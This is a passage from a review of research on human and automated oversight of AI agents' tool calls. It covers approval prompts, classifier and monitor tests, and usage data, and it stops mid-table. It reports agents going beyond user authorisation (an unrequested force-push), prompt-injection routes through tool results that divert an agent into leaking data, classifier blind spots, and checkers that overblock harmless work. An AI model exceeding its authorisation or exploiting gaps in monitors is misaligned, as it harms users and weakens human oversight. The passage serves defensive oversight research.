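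Dissanayake and colleagues define three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work, measured by self-reports. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to get evidence, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether the person found and fixed the defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

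Most of them had done extra checks. The table shows how far they got.

| How far participants got with a silent defect | Tasks (of 71) |
| --- | --- |
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects by other routes. In the largest group of failures, 23 tasks, people checked in a generic way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what could be wrong with this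 particular function.

In five other tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't understand what it meant. An approver makes a similar mistake when they read that the agent copied the raw rows and still send the file.

Smart glasses also recorded participants' eye movements. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants who fixed the defect made fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per minute than those who missed it, about 147 against 167. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made more fixations per minute when they fixed the defect. In this study, gaze could show that someone had looked at a line of code, but not reliably whether they had understood it. Heart rate and breathing, measured with a watch, did not distinguish success from failure either.

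Time looked like a better marker. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on defects they recognised and 5.8 on those they missed, though part of that gap must come from the repair, because only people who found a defect had to correct it. Self-ratings of thoroughness were also somewhat informative. The 16 people with mixed results rated themselves nearly a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. Confidence ratings were almost the same whether people had succeeded or not, so a product's designers would learn little by having it ask reviewers how sure they were.

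More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success varied from 1 in 12 on one task to 9 in 12 on another, so these rates depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants were also reviewing finished code, which they could test, whereas a person deciding whether to send an email cannot try it first.

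### Watching the agent work

People who follow an agent live see each step of the run as it happens. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that operate graphical interfaces, clicking and typing on web pages as a person would. Dark patterns are page designs that steer people towards choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. The researchers built 16 sample sites, each with one dark pattern.

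Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent, on the other eight. For the supervised tasks, they watched recorded videos of the agent's runs beside its written plan. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping it as disagreement. Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the deceptive design in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows better avoidance under supervision in 10 tasks, no difference in four and worse avoidance in two.

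Some of the improvement probably came from the agent. In an earlier phase without supervisors, Operator avoided the dark pattern on 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Supervised runs went well on the 11, with avoidance of about 91% or more on each. On the five where Operator had left the decision to a person, supervisors did much less well:

| Design on which Operator had stopped to ask | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
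| --- | --- | --- |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Apparently compulsory registration | 40% | 25% |

These are the tasks most like an approval prompt. Supervisors still did better than people working alone on four of them, but each percentage comes from only about ten people. A supervisor could avoid most of the dark patterns by stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, and many did. Every task contained a dark pattern, so the experiment could not show how often this caution would have blocked harmless work.

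Tang and colleagues describe attentional tunnelling, in which supervisors focus on the agent's chosen path and lose sight of the rest of the page. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Supervisors reported not noticing a dark pattern 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone. The difference is small but consistent with the interviews. Endsley blamed the display for a similar combination of good local and poor global awareness in the Cali crash.

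The split screen added to the difficulty. Eight participants described switching between the plan and the browser and missing actions as the page changed. Thirteen had to guess the agent's reasons, such as whether it had chosen a product because it was the cheapest. While working out what the agent was doing, they weren't examining the page. Participants thus lost some awareness of the situation even while following the run, which is a reason to doubt that keeping a person present is enough to preserve it. The study had no comparison group that joined only when a decision was needed, so it didn't measure how much watching helped.

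### Checks part-way through the run

Reading everything at the end and watching everything live both take a lot of effort. *When Should Users Check?* looks for a schedule in between. In its first study, eight people dealt with errors by real agents, and they repeatedly confirmed whether the result looked right and, if it did not, diagnosed the error by going through the steps from the start, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

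They turned this sequence into a model of the expected time. Suppose the person has confirmed that everything up to step i is right, and the next check comes at step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = c + P · V(j) + Σ Pₘ · [diagnosis + correction + redoing steps m to j + V(m − 1)].

Here c is the time the check takes, P is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j is right, Pₘ is the probability that the first error is at step m, and the sum runs over the steps between the two checks. V is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task from a given point. The program works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the next check that makes the total smallest. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a ten-step run is error-free only about 35% of the time, so checking only at the end usually means a long search and much repeated work.

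The experiment compared this schedule of intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Almost all the benefit came from runs with an early error, where the checks saved about 29% of the time. They saved 2% when the error was in the middle and added 4.5% when it was late.

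Each check also took 38% less time, because people only had to consider the steps since the last one. A reviewer who keeps leaving and returning could resume from a point where she knew the run was right, instead of rebuilding the whole history at every prompt.

But the study measured time and preference, not whether people detected harm. In the survey, 83% of respondents agreed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors, but that is their opinion. The agent could correct all the planted errors, such as a wrong ingredient or an out-of-stock item it had failed to replace, by redoing the work, whereas redoing the work would not undo a file leak. The researchers suggest adding factors besides time to the model and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

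The model also assumes that people who check a wrong state always notice the error. Even in the preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed most silent defects. If people can miss errors, each check is worth less, and the best schedule may change.

The model treats everything before a confirmed step as correct, so a violation that builds up over several steps can go unnoticed. In the invoice task, a reviewer might check after the agent writes report.csv, see a well-formed file, and confirm. At the next check she would look only at the steps since then and find an email to the right person. Both checks would pass, even though the steps together broke one of the user's restrictions. Checks of recent steps therefore need to include the user's restrictions and the origin of each file, as would a change history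 for an agent.

### Remedies and whether anyone has tried them on approvers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that displays are only part of the answer. They ask developers to build interfaces that maintain or restore situation awareness and to add points of friction (deliberate pauses that make people think). They ask the organisations that deploy agents to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise signs of fatigue, and keep up their skill in the underlying work. Their paper connects earlier research to agents and does not test these measures.

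Only the displays have been tested directly on people approving agent actions, in Hossain and colleagues' study. Yan tested reducing the number of prompts and writing rules in advance, and neither made people more selective. The nearest evidence for the other remedies comes from people doing other tasks.

The interface could add friction by requiring reviewers to answer a question, such as "What does report.csv contain?", before the approval buttons work. A reviewer who had seen the rows copied but hadn't connected them with the email might then do so. One who had never seen them would realize she didn't know the answer and have a reason to open the log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest studying cognitive forcing functions, which make people reason before they accept a machine's suggestion, because their own interface left people overconfident. Neither they nor Hossain and colleagues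 asked approvers such a question. Li and colleagues interrupted users with an alert, and three-quarters still noticed nothing, but an alert doesn't require users to think about a particular fact. People might still type the first plausible answer after fifty prompts.

In batch review, the agent would prepare several actions and hold them until a person judges them together. Two participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted something similar, with the agent's questions grouped into one interruption. The intermediate checks in *When Should Users Check?* are the closest test, since each covers several steps, but those steps had already happened. Reviewing pending actions together could expose some cumulative violations, such as three €200 orders that together exceed a €500 limit. It could also encourage people to approve ten actions with one click. No approval experiment described so far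 compares batch review with approving actions one at a time.

Planted errors are fake harmful requests that a system inserts to keep reviewers alert, and it tells them afterwards whether they caught one. Anthropic's vendor planted one dangerous command per tester, to measure the testers rather than train them. Dissanayake and colleagues' results from programmers suggest that a visible failure may briefly make people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and participants overall did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%). If the effect is real, it fades after one task with correct code, so planted errors would have to be frequent to be useful.

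The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Practice with the interface could explain some of the improvement, since every participant received the feedback.

None of these experiments tested rotating approvers, which involves a trade-off that the other measures don't. A fresh reviewer is less tired, but she hasn't followed the run and may never have seen the user's request. If missing knowledge is the main problem, rotation makes it worse unless the handover includes the task state. Rotation makes more sense for a stream of unrelated requests, where no history is lost when reviewers change.

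Training people to recognise their own fatigue is also untested here, and Dissanayake and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it would work. Their interviewees often noticed a lapse only after something broke, and their programmers stayed confident through most of their failures. Maintaining skill has better support, because the more proficient programmers caught more defects. But those programmers arrived with different abilities, so the correlation doesn't show that an organisation can maintain its reviewers' skill by having them do some of the work by hand. It also doesn't show that the skill would help with an email whose only fault is where the attachment came from.

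## Tests of automatic checkers with and without the run's history

To test a program that approves or blocks an agent's calls, researchers can run it on a call with the run's history, delete part of the history, and run it on the same call again. Any change in its verdicts shows how much they depended on the deleted part. This is almost the same as making a person forget part of a run and judge the call again, which an experimenter can't do. Programs also don't tire, so fatigue can't distort the comparison.

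### A monitor that tracks where files came from

Hossain and colleagues showed their volunteers consequence statements. In real use, software would have to write these statements, so the researchers built a monitor to do it and tested it without people. The monitor traces which data went into which file and checks each consequential call against the user's policy. It doesn't use a language model or read what the agent writes about its work, and each check takes about 24 milliseconds.

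For the main test, Hossain and colleagues used 24 attack scenarios that had played no part in developing the monitor, and matched each with a harmless counterpart. They scripted five variants of each attack and each counterpart, which gave 120 checkpoints (moments just before a consequential call) with a violation and 120 without. The monitor detected 107 of the 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for the other six. It detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. Variants of one scenario resemble each other, so these figures are less certain than they would be with 120 independent attacks.

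The researchers then removed parts of the monitor one at a time, and in a separate test left gaps in its record.

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected (of 80) | False alerts (of 120 harmless checkpoints) | Attack runs in which the agent still did something forbidden (of 120) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 69 (86.2%) | 5 | 6 |
| No lineage links | 48 (60.0%) | 6 | 18 |
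| No comparison with the user's policy | 30 (37.5%) | 15 | 27 |
| No cumulative state | 16 (20.0%) | 3 | 31 |
| Gaps in the record | 51 (63.8%) | 8 | 8 |

With no monitor to block its calls, the same agent did something forbidden in 52 of the 120 attack runs.

Detection inevitably collapsed without cumulative state, because a single call does not reveal a cumulative violation. With a record of events but no links between files, the monitor still detected 60% of cumulative violations, and the links added about another quarter. Removing the user's policy worsened results more than removing the links did, and it tripled the false alerts. Without a restriction to check against, software can only warn about actions that look sensitive, many of which are harmless.

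The user study's log added the user's restriction and the run's history together, so the study left open whether either would have been enough alone. The monitor's results help with that question. For the monitor, at least, neither was enough alone. A user who comes back to a prompt knows her restriction but not the steps the agent has taken, much like the monitor without cumulative state. A manager who opens the full log but has never seen the user's request is closer to the monitor without the policy.

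The monitor also prevented some harmless work. Hossain and colleagues ran two small open models as agents and had the monitor block both violations and unknowns. The number of runs with forbidden effects fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, while harmless tasks completed, out of 120, fell from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. Counting unknowns, the monitor would have blocked 7 of the 120 harmless checkpoints. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 consequential calls were harmful, it would block about 9 of the harmful calls and about 58 harmless ones.

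When the record had gaps, the monitor returned "unknown" more often and blocked those calls, so the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%, compared with 83% and 88% for the two agents when the record was complete. Few attacks succeeded, but only because the monitor refused whatever it could not trace. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such calls to a person instead and stating what evidence is missing. The reviewer would then at least know what to look for.

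### The same action with and without permission

A stricter test gives a checker the same action twice, once when the user has authorized it and once when she hasn't. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) did this in *MobileGrail* with a checker small enough to run on a phone, where it judges an agent's taps and text entries in the phone's apps. The checker receives the user's request, the current screen and up to three previous steps. It also keeps a short running record of what the user has authorized, including details the agent looked up, such as a phone number from a message.

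With the full record, the checker judged both actions correctly in 22 of 35 pairs. A version trained without the part about authorization did so in 7. Tossing a coin for each action would get about 9 pairs right, so without that part of the record the checker could not tell the two situations apart. Both versions had the user's request, but the second lacked the record of how the agent had filled in the request's details. A reviewer lacks the same information when a user has said "cancel my job" and the prompt names a job she doesn't recognize.

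Zhang and colleagues also replaced the authorization record with a free-form summary. The checker then judged 18 pairs correctly and allowed 19.3% of violations, up from 13.4% with the record. The record has separate fields for what the user authorized and instructions that merely appeared on a screen, while a summary can mix the two. Many agent interfaces give users a prose summary, so the result is a modest reason to prefer separate fields.

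Even a complete history may not show what a command will do, because that can depend on code that nobody has opened. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks a coding agent to run a project's tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They used a language model as the approver and varied the information it received.

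| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

When the approver saw more of the dialogue, it prevented more harm but also blocked more of the harmless counterparts. Asking it to predict the command's effects made it more cautious but no more selective. The false blocks almost disappeared only when Wu and colleagues first ran the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gave the approver a short report of what changed.

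Few people want a build tool to erase their source code, so these tasks hardly test the user's restrictions. That may be why the command and its effects were sufficient. In the invoice task, a trial run would show an email going to the auditor with a file attached, but the reviewer would still need to know what the user had forbidden. A trial run also suits file deletion better than email, because software can restore a deleted file from a snapshot but cannot recall an email. Wu and colleagues therefore had to cut off the network.

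### What Anthropic's classifier reads

Anthropic's automatic checker for Claude Code is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of its calls, such as the contents of files it has read. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it leaves these out because an agent might write a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved something, and because hostile instructions usually enter a run through tool results.

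Anthropic tested the alternatives on its collection of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier did worse when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic added these together, so the test can't show which of them caused the decline. When the classifier received only tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed fewer violations than any other version but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Anthropic published no figures for either variant.

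Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of leaving out tool results. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in a list of jobs or made it up.

The version that Anthropic adopted wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. With only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All 52 were actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out violations that nobody noticed. Cumulative violations are probably the easiest to overlook.

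In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, after a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), the agent force-pushed, which can overwrite the shared history. The user had not mentioned force-pushing. An approval prompt that quotes the user's words could mislead a person the same way, since "clean up old branches" printed above a command that deletes branches looks a lot like permission.

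The classifier made this judgement poorly in an independent test that used vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to clean up or restart things, where the permitted and forbidden targets closely resembled each other. The classifier judged 160 actions, missing 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocking 31.9% of the authorized ones. These rates add up to 102%, about the same as the 100% that a checker ignoring its input would average. The agent made another 93 changes by editing files inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases on the boundary of what the user had allowed.

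Anthropic later improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs and reported which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic then told the classifier whether a repository is public or private, what state its code is in, and where different kinds of data may go. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic did not report how much each addition contributed.

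Repository visibility describes the destination and code state describes the work at risk, unlike a file the agent has read. The surrounding software can look up both without asking the agent. A human reviewer could use them too, and "This repository is public" would fit on one line of an approval prompt.

### The agent's own explanation

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, tested the effect of the agent's prose separately by deleting only the reasoning it gives just before a call. They left the request, the history and the call unchanged, and ran several checkers on both versions. On test cases with planted instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 caught as many attacks without the reasoning and raised fewer false alarms (down 3.2 points), apparently because the reasoning repeated the planted instructions. Three other checkers raised more false alarms without the reasoning, by 3.6,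 5.0 and 11.9 points, and a fourth did not change.

They also hid the user's request from one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. On a set of harmful requests, deleting the agent's reasoning lowered the model's detection by 4.4 points when the request was hidden, but did not lower it when the model could see the request. The model apparently used the reasoning as a substitute for the user's own words. If people do the same, an agent's explanation will influence a reviewer most when the approval prompt omits the request, as conventional prompts do.

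Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI typically gives the automatic reviewer for Codex, its coding agent, the agent's updates and tool results as well as the user's messages, according to its documentation. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests and refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. When they attacked their own system, they could sometimes mislead the reviewer into approving a command. The two companies used different test cases, so their error rates cannot show which design is better.

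### Why people may differ

The tests give fairly strong support for showing the user's stated limits in a human approver's prompt, along with a record of the agent's actions that comes from software instead of the agent. The support for hiding the agent's explanation is weaker, because some checkers did better with it. Both conclusions are inferred from tests of programs, and people may use the same information quite differently.

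A language model processes all the text it receives, though it may weigh it badly, while people skip things. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers still approved unsafe requests when shown the restriction and the full log, and the classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved. Information that is enough for software may therefore not be enough for a person, especially if it makes the approval prompt longer.

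People also know things that no record contains. A developer may remember that a colleague is still using a branch, or she can ask him. A test that removes the history from an automatic checker's input could therefore overstate how much a person would struggle with an approval prompt without the history.

A checker that does worse without part of its usual input may also be reacting partly to the unfamiliar format rather than to the missing facts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote calls as shell commands that did the same thing, and four of five specialized checkers then wrongly blocked 21 to 47 percentage points more of the harmless calls. The results for the strongest general-purpose models barely changed. An unfamiliar format would probably bother a person much less.

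Tests of automatic checkers are weakest as evidence about people when they concern the agent's explanations. These explanations can mislead people, as one did the participant with the wrong pizza order in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. But a manager who cannot read shell commands may need the agent's explanation to know what she is approving, while a classifier trained on code does not.

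## Records of use and interviews with people who approve agent actions

Usage data and interviews are the closest evidence of what people do with their own agents over months of ordinary work, which experiments can't show. Companies collect the usage data from their products, and in the interviews developers describe how they supervise agents. Nearly all of this evidence concerns software development, and the companies publish summaries rather than the data.

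### Prompts and plans

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. In March it had reported 93%. The company doesn't explain the difference or say whether it counted the same way both times. If the figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have been reading the prompts less, or newer models may have been requesting fewer commands that anyone would object to.

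Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes Claude Code's planning mode as a way to review and edit everything the agent intends to do before it starts, instead of approving each step. Users reject 39% of the plans they see, a much higher rate than for individual prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans but often click through prompts by reflex.

That is plausible, but a plan also gives the user more to disagree with. A safe plan may still not be what she wanted, and rejecting it wastes little because the agent hasn't done the work yet. A plan is also easier to judge, because she has just been thinking about what she wants and there are no earlier steps to know about. So users might reject more plans than prompts even if they read both with equal care. Anthropic didn't publish reasons for the rejections, so any of these explanations could be right.

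Reading the plan carefully would not have prevented the leak in the invoice task either. The plan would have been to add up the rows, write a report and email it to the auditor. A sensible user would have approved that, because the agent had not yet opened the vendor's note containing the instructions that diverted it.

### What an approval rate can't measure

Let h be the share of prompts that are harmful, u the unsafe approval rate and l the legitimate approval rate. The overall approval rate is then

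a = h·u + (1 − h)·l.

Usage records give a, but the question about reviewers concerns u. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Of 10,000 prompts, 10 are harmful, and a reviewer who approves 97% refuses 300 in all. She could be either of these two people:

| Reviewer | Harmful prompts refused (of 10) | Harmless prompts refused (of 9,990) | Overall approval rate | Unsafe approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
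| Catches every harmful prompt | 10 | 290 | 97% | 0% |
| Catches none | 0 | 300 | 97% | 100% |

The two approvers' legitimate approval rates are 97.1% and 97.0%. To tell them apart by their overall approval rates, an analyst would have to know, to within a tenth of a percentage point, how often each refuses harmless requests.

A 97% approval rate rules out perfect detection only if more than 3% of prompts are harmful. If 5% were harmful, a reviewer who refused 3% of all prompts would approve at least two in five of the harmful ones. The real share is probably much lower. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API, and judged only 0.8% irreversible. Most of those were presumably wanted. Many harmless reads don't trigger approval prompts, so the harmful share should be somewhat higher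 among prompts than among all tool calls, but nobody has published it.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% means 400 fewer refusals per 10,000 prompts. If only 10 of those prompts are harmful, as in the example, nearly all of the change must come from requests that would have done no harm, such as commands the user would have written differently. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers could measure detection because the company knew which prompt was dangerous, whereas nobody has labelled the prompts in ordinary use.

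### Permissions that outlast the prompt

An approval rate also covers only the prompts that appear, and many users have reduced how many they see. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow every command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second rule is almost as permissive as the first, since a Python program can delete or upload files. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one of these two, or only of users who wrote a rule, in which case about half did.

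At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. OpenAI found a similar habit in its own internal traffic, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with the word "python". It adds that people approve commands without fully understanding the consequences because they lack expertise, are tired, or both.

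These rules change what a user knows when a prompt appears. In the invoice task, a user without any rules might have had to approve the script that wrote report.csv, and could have noticed that it copied rows instead of adding them. With a rule that allows Python, the script runs without a prompt, and the email is the first action she is asked to approve. Fewer prompts should tire her less, but the agent will have done more unseen work before each one.

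Safer ways of reducing prompts also reduce awareness. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes a sandbox in which the agent can write only to its workspace and cannot reach the network by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Unlike an allow-rule, it limits the damage a mistake can do. But the user still sees less of the run, and she may have to answer a request to go outside the sandbox knowing little about the work inside it.

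### Harm in sessions that people approved

Anthropic published one comparison of outcomes, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The comparison included only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The model also graded, from 0 to 10, how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

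Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where an automatic checker reviewed the actions. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested. It didn't publish the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the pipeline flagged each kind. If it flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 automatic ones, serious unrequested harm would occur in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and about 7 of every 10,000 automatic ones, so automatic review would have no advantage. For the two rates of harm to be equal, the pipeline would have to flag automatic sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That is a large difference, but it is possible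 because agents under automatic review run longer without stopping and have more time to do something that gets flagged.

Users also chose their own mode. Automatic review wasn't yet the default, and Anthropic had advised people in March that it did not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have kept approving actions manually when working on live systems, where severe harm is possible. The manual sessions may therefore have been riskier from the start. A fair comparison would require assigning the mode at random, or at least matching sessions by what the agent could access.

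The grader could have made mistakes, and Anthropic reports no check of its grades against human ones. Random mistakes that affect both modes equally would tend to shrink the relative gap. Mistakes that depend on the mode could widen it, for instance if the grader treated a user's click on "allow" differently from a typed request.

For situation awareness, it matters most that a person did not necessarily approve every action in a manual session. Many users had standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and some of the harm may have come from those commands. The comparison shows that serious unrequested actions happen in sessions under manual approval, but not how many of them someone looked at and allowed.

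### Approving less and interrupting more

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, compared new and experienced Claude Code users on both methods. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. On this view, the interruptions are a sign of active monitoring.

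The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones. The share of turns in which users intervened rose with experience from 5% to 9%, nearly doubling but increasing by only four percentage points.

The study compares users with different levels of experience, and the most experienced used the product unusually heavily. Its figures on automatic approval cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day for up to five months. These users may have trusted agents from the start. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each action. Automatic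 approval might also make turns last longer, which would give users more time to interrupt even if they watched no more closely than before.

Users' reasons for interrupting an agent give some idea of what they had noticed. Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, which suggests that they were following the work. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, but a user can stop an agent for running too long without knowing what it has done. Other common reasons were that the user already had enough help (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%). The study doesn't list stopping a harmful action as a reason, though the corrections could include such cases.

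The shift has mixed implications for awareness. Someone who watches a run could stop the agent as it copies the raw rows or starts following the vendor's note, even if neither step raises a prompt. But people who watch have to stay vigilant, with no pauses in which to catch up. The agent can also send an email faster than a person can read the line announcing it, so interruption works better for runs that drift slowly than for single irreversible calls.

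Three months later, in May, Anthropic was more cautious. It wrote that supervision by interruption "too is fallible", because the user has to be technical and attentive enough to notice that the agent has drifted. It expects the method to work less well as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

Other figures in the February study also suggest that people supervise agents less closely as the work gets harder. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, and Anthropic regards both figures as upper bounds. Among Anthropic's own employees, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen because less went wrong or because people looked less, and the count alone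 isn't enough to tell which.

### How experienced developers say they oversee agents

Interviews can also show what users think they are doing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and then through interviewees, and paid each participant $40 or the equivalent. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and all but one used agents several times a week.

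Dhanorkar and colleagues sorted what these developers did into four forms of oversight work:

- *A priori control* happens before the task. Developers configure the agent's permissions, list commands it must never run, and maintain a file of standing instructions about the project.
- *Co-planning* means drafting and revising a plan with the agent, and dividing the work into pieces small enough to test separately.
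- *Real-time monitoring* means following the agent's actions or reasoning as it works and stopping it if necessary.
- *Post hoc review* covers reading the finished code, testing it and asking for repairs. Participants talked about this form most.

Participants rarely monitored agents in real time, the form of monitoring closest to answering approval prompts. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who did only glanced at it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too small to need watching. Anthropic's records give this some support, since the median Claude Code turn lasted only about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and habits that suit short tasks may fail on turns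 that long.

Watching the agent also seemed to help little. One developer found that an agent that had gone wrong would not get back on track even with the right information, so it was more practical to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. If correcting an agent midway takes as much work as correcting it at the end, a developer has little reason to watch it work.

Reviewing at the end was also difficult because the developers had not written the code. One said her understanding of it was "very surface level" and spent a long time working out how to change a font size. After each repair, developers had to reread everything because the agent might have changed other parts. They responded with four shortcuts.

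They trusted the agent's plan and any code that passed its tests, and they skimmed the output, the summary and the agent's reasons for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent where they lacked the knowledge to check it, and one shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but two of them rely on material the agent produced. One participant checked that the agent's changes matched its stated reasons, which can reveal inconsistencies but not a mistake present in both. Tests are more independent if a person wrote them, and several participants said that relying on tests worked only as well as the tests themselves. Tests of report.csv would not have failed just because the file contained data the auditor was not supposed to see.

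The interviewees didn't use these shortcuts for everything. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose well-equipped experts as likely models of good practice. They expect less experienced users to find oversight harder, but didn't interview any.

### When practitioners read and when they can't keep up

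In a later study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners directly about approval prompts. They interviewed 18 between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more to see whether the same patterns held. They found interviewees through their professional network, choosing for variety of role, experience and country. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden and most of the rest in Brazil, China or the Netherlands, and 12 used Claude Code. The researchers shared the survey through industry contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and other social networks, and paid neither interviewees nor survey respondents.

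The researchers screened out people who had never noticed a prompt, which left 107 of the 115 to answer the questions about permissions. These respondents could give more than one answer.

| What respondents reported | Share of 107 |
| --- | --- |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
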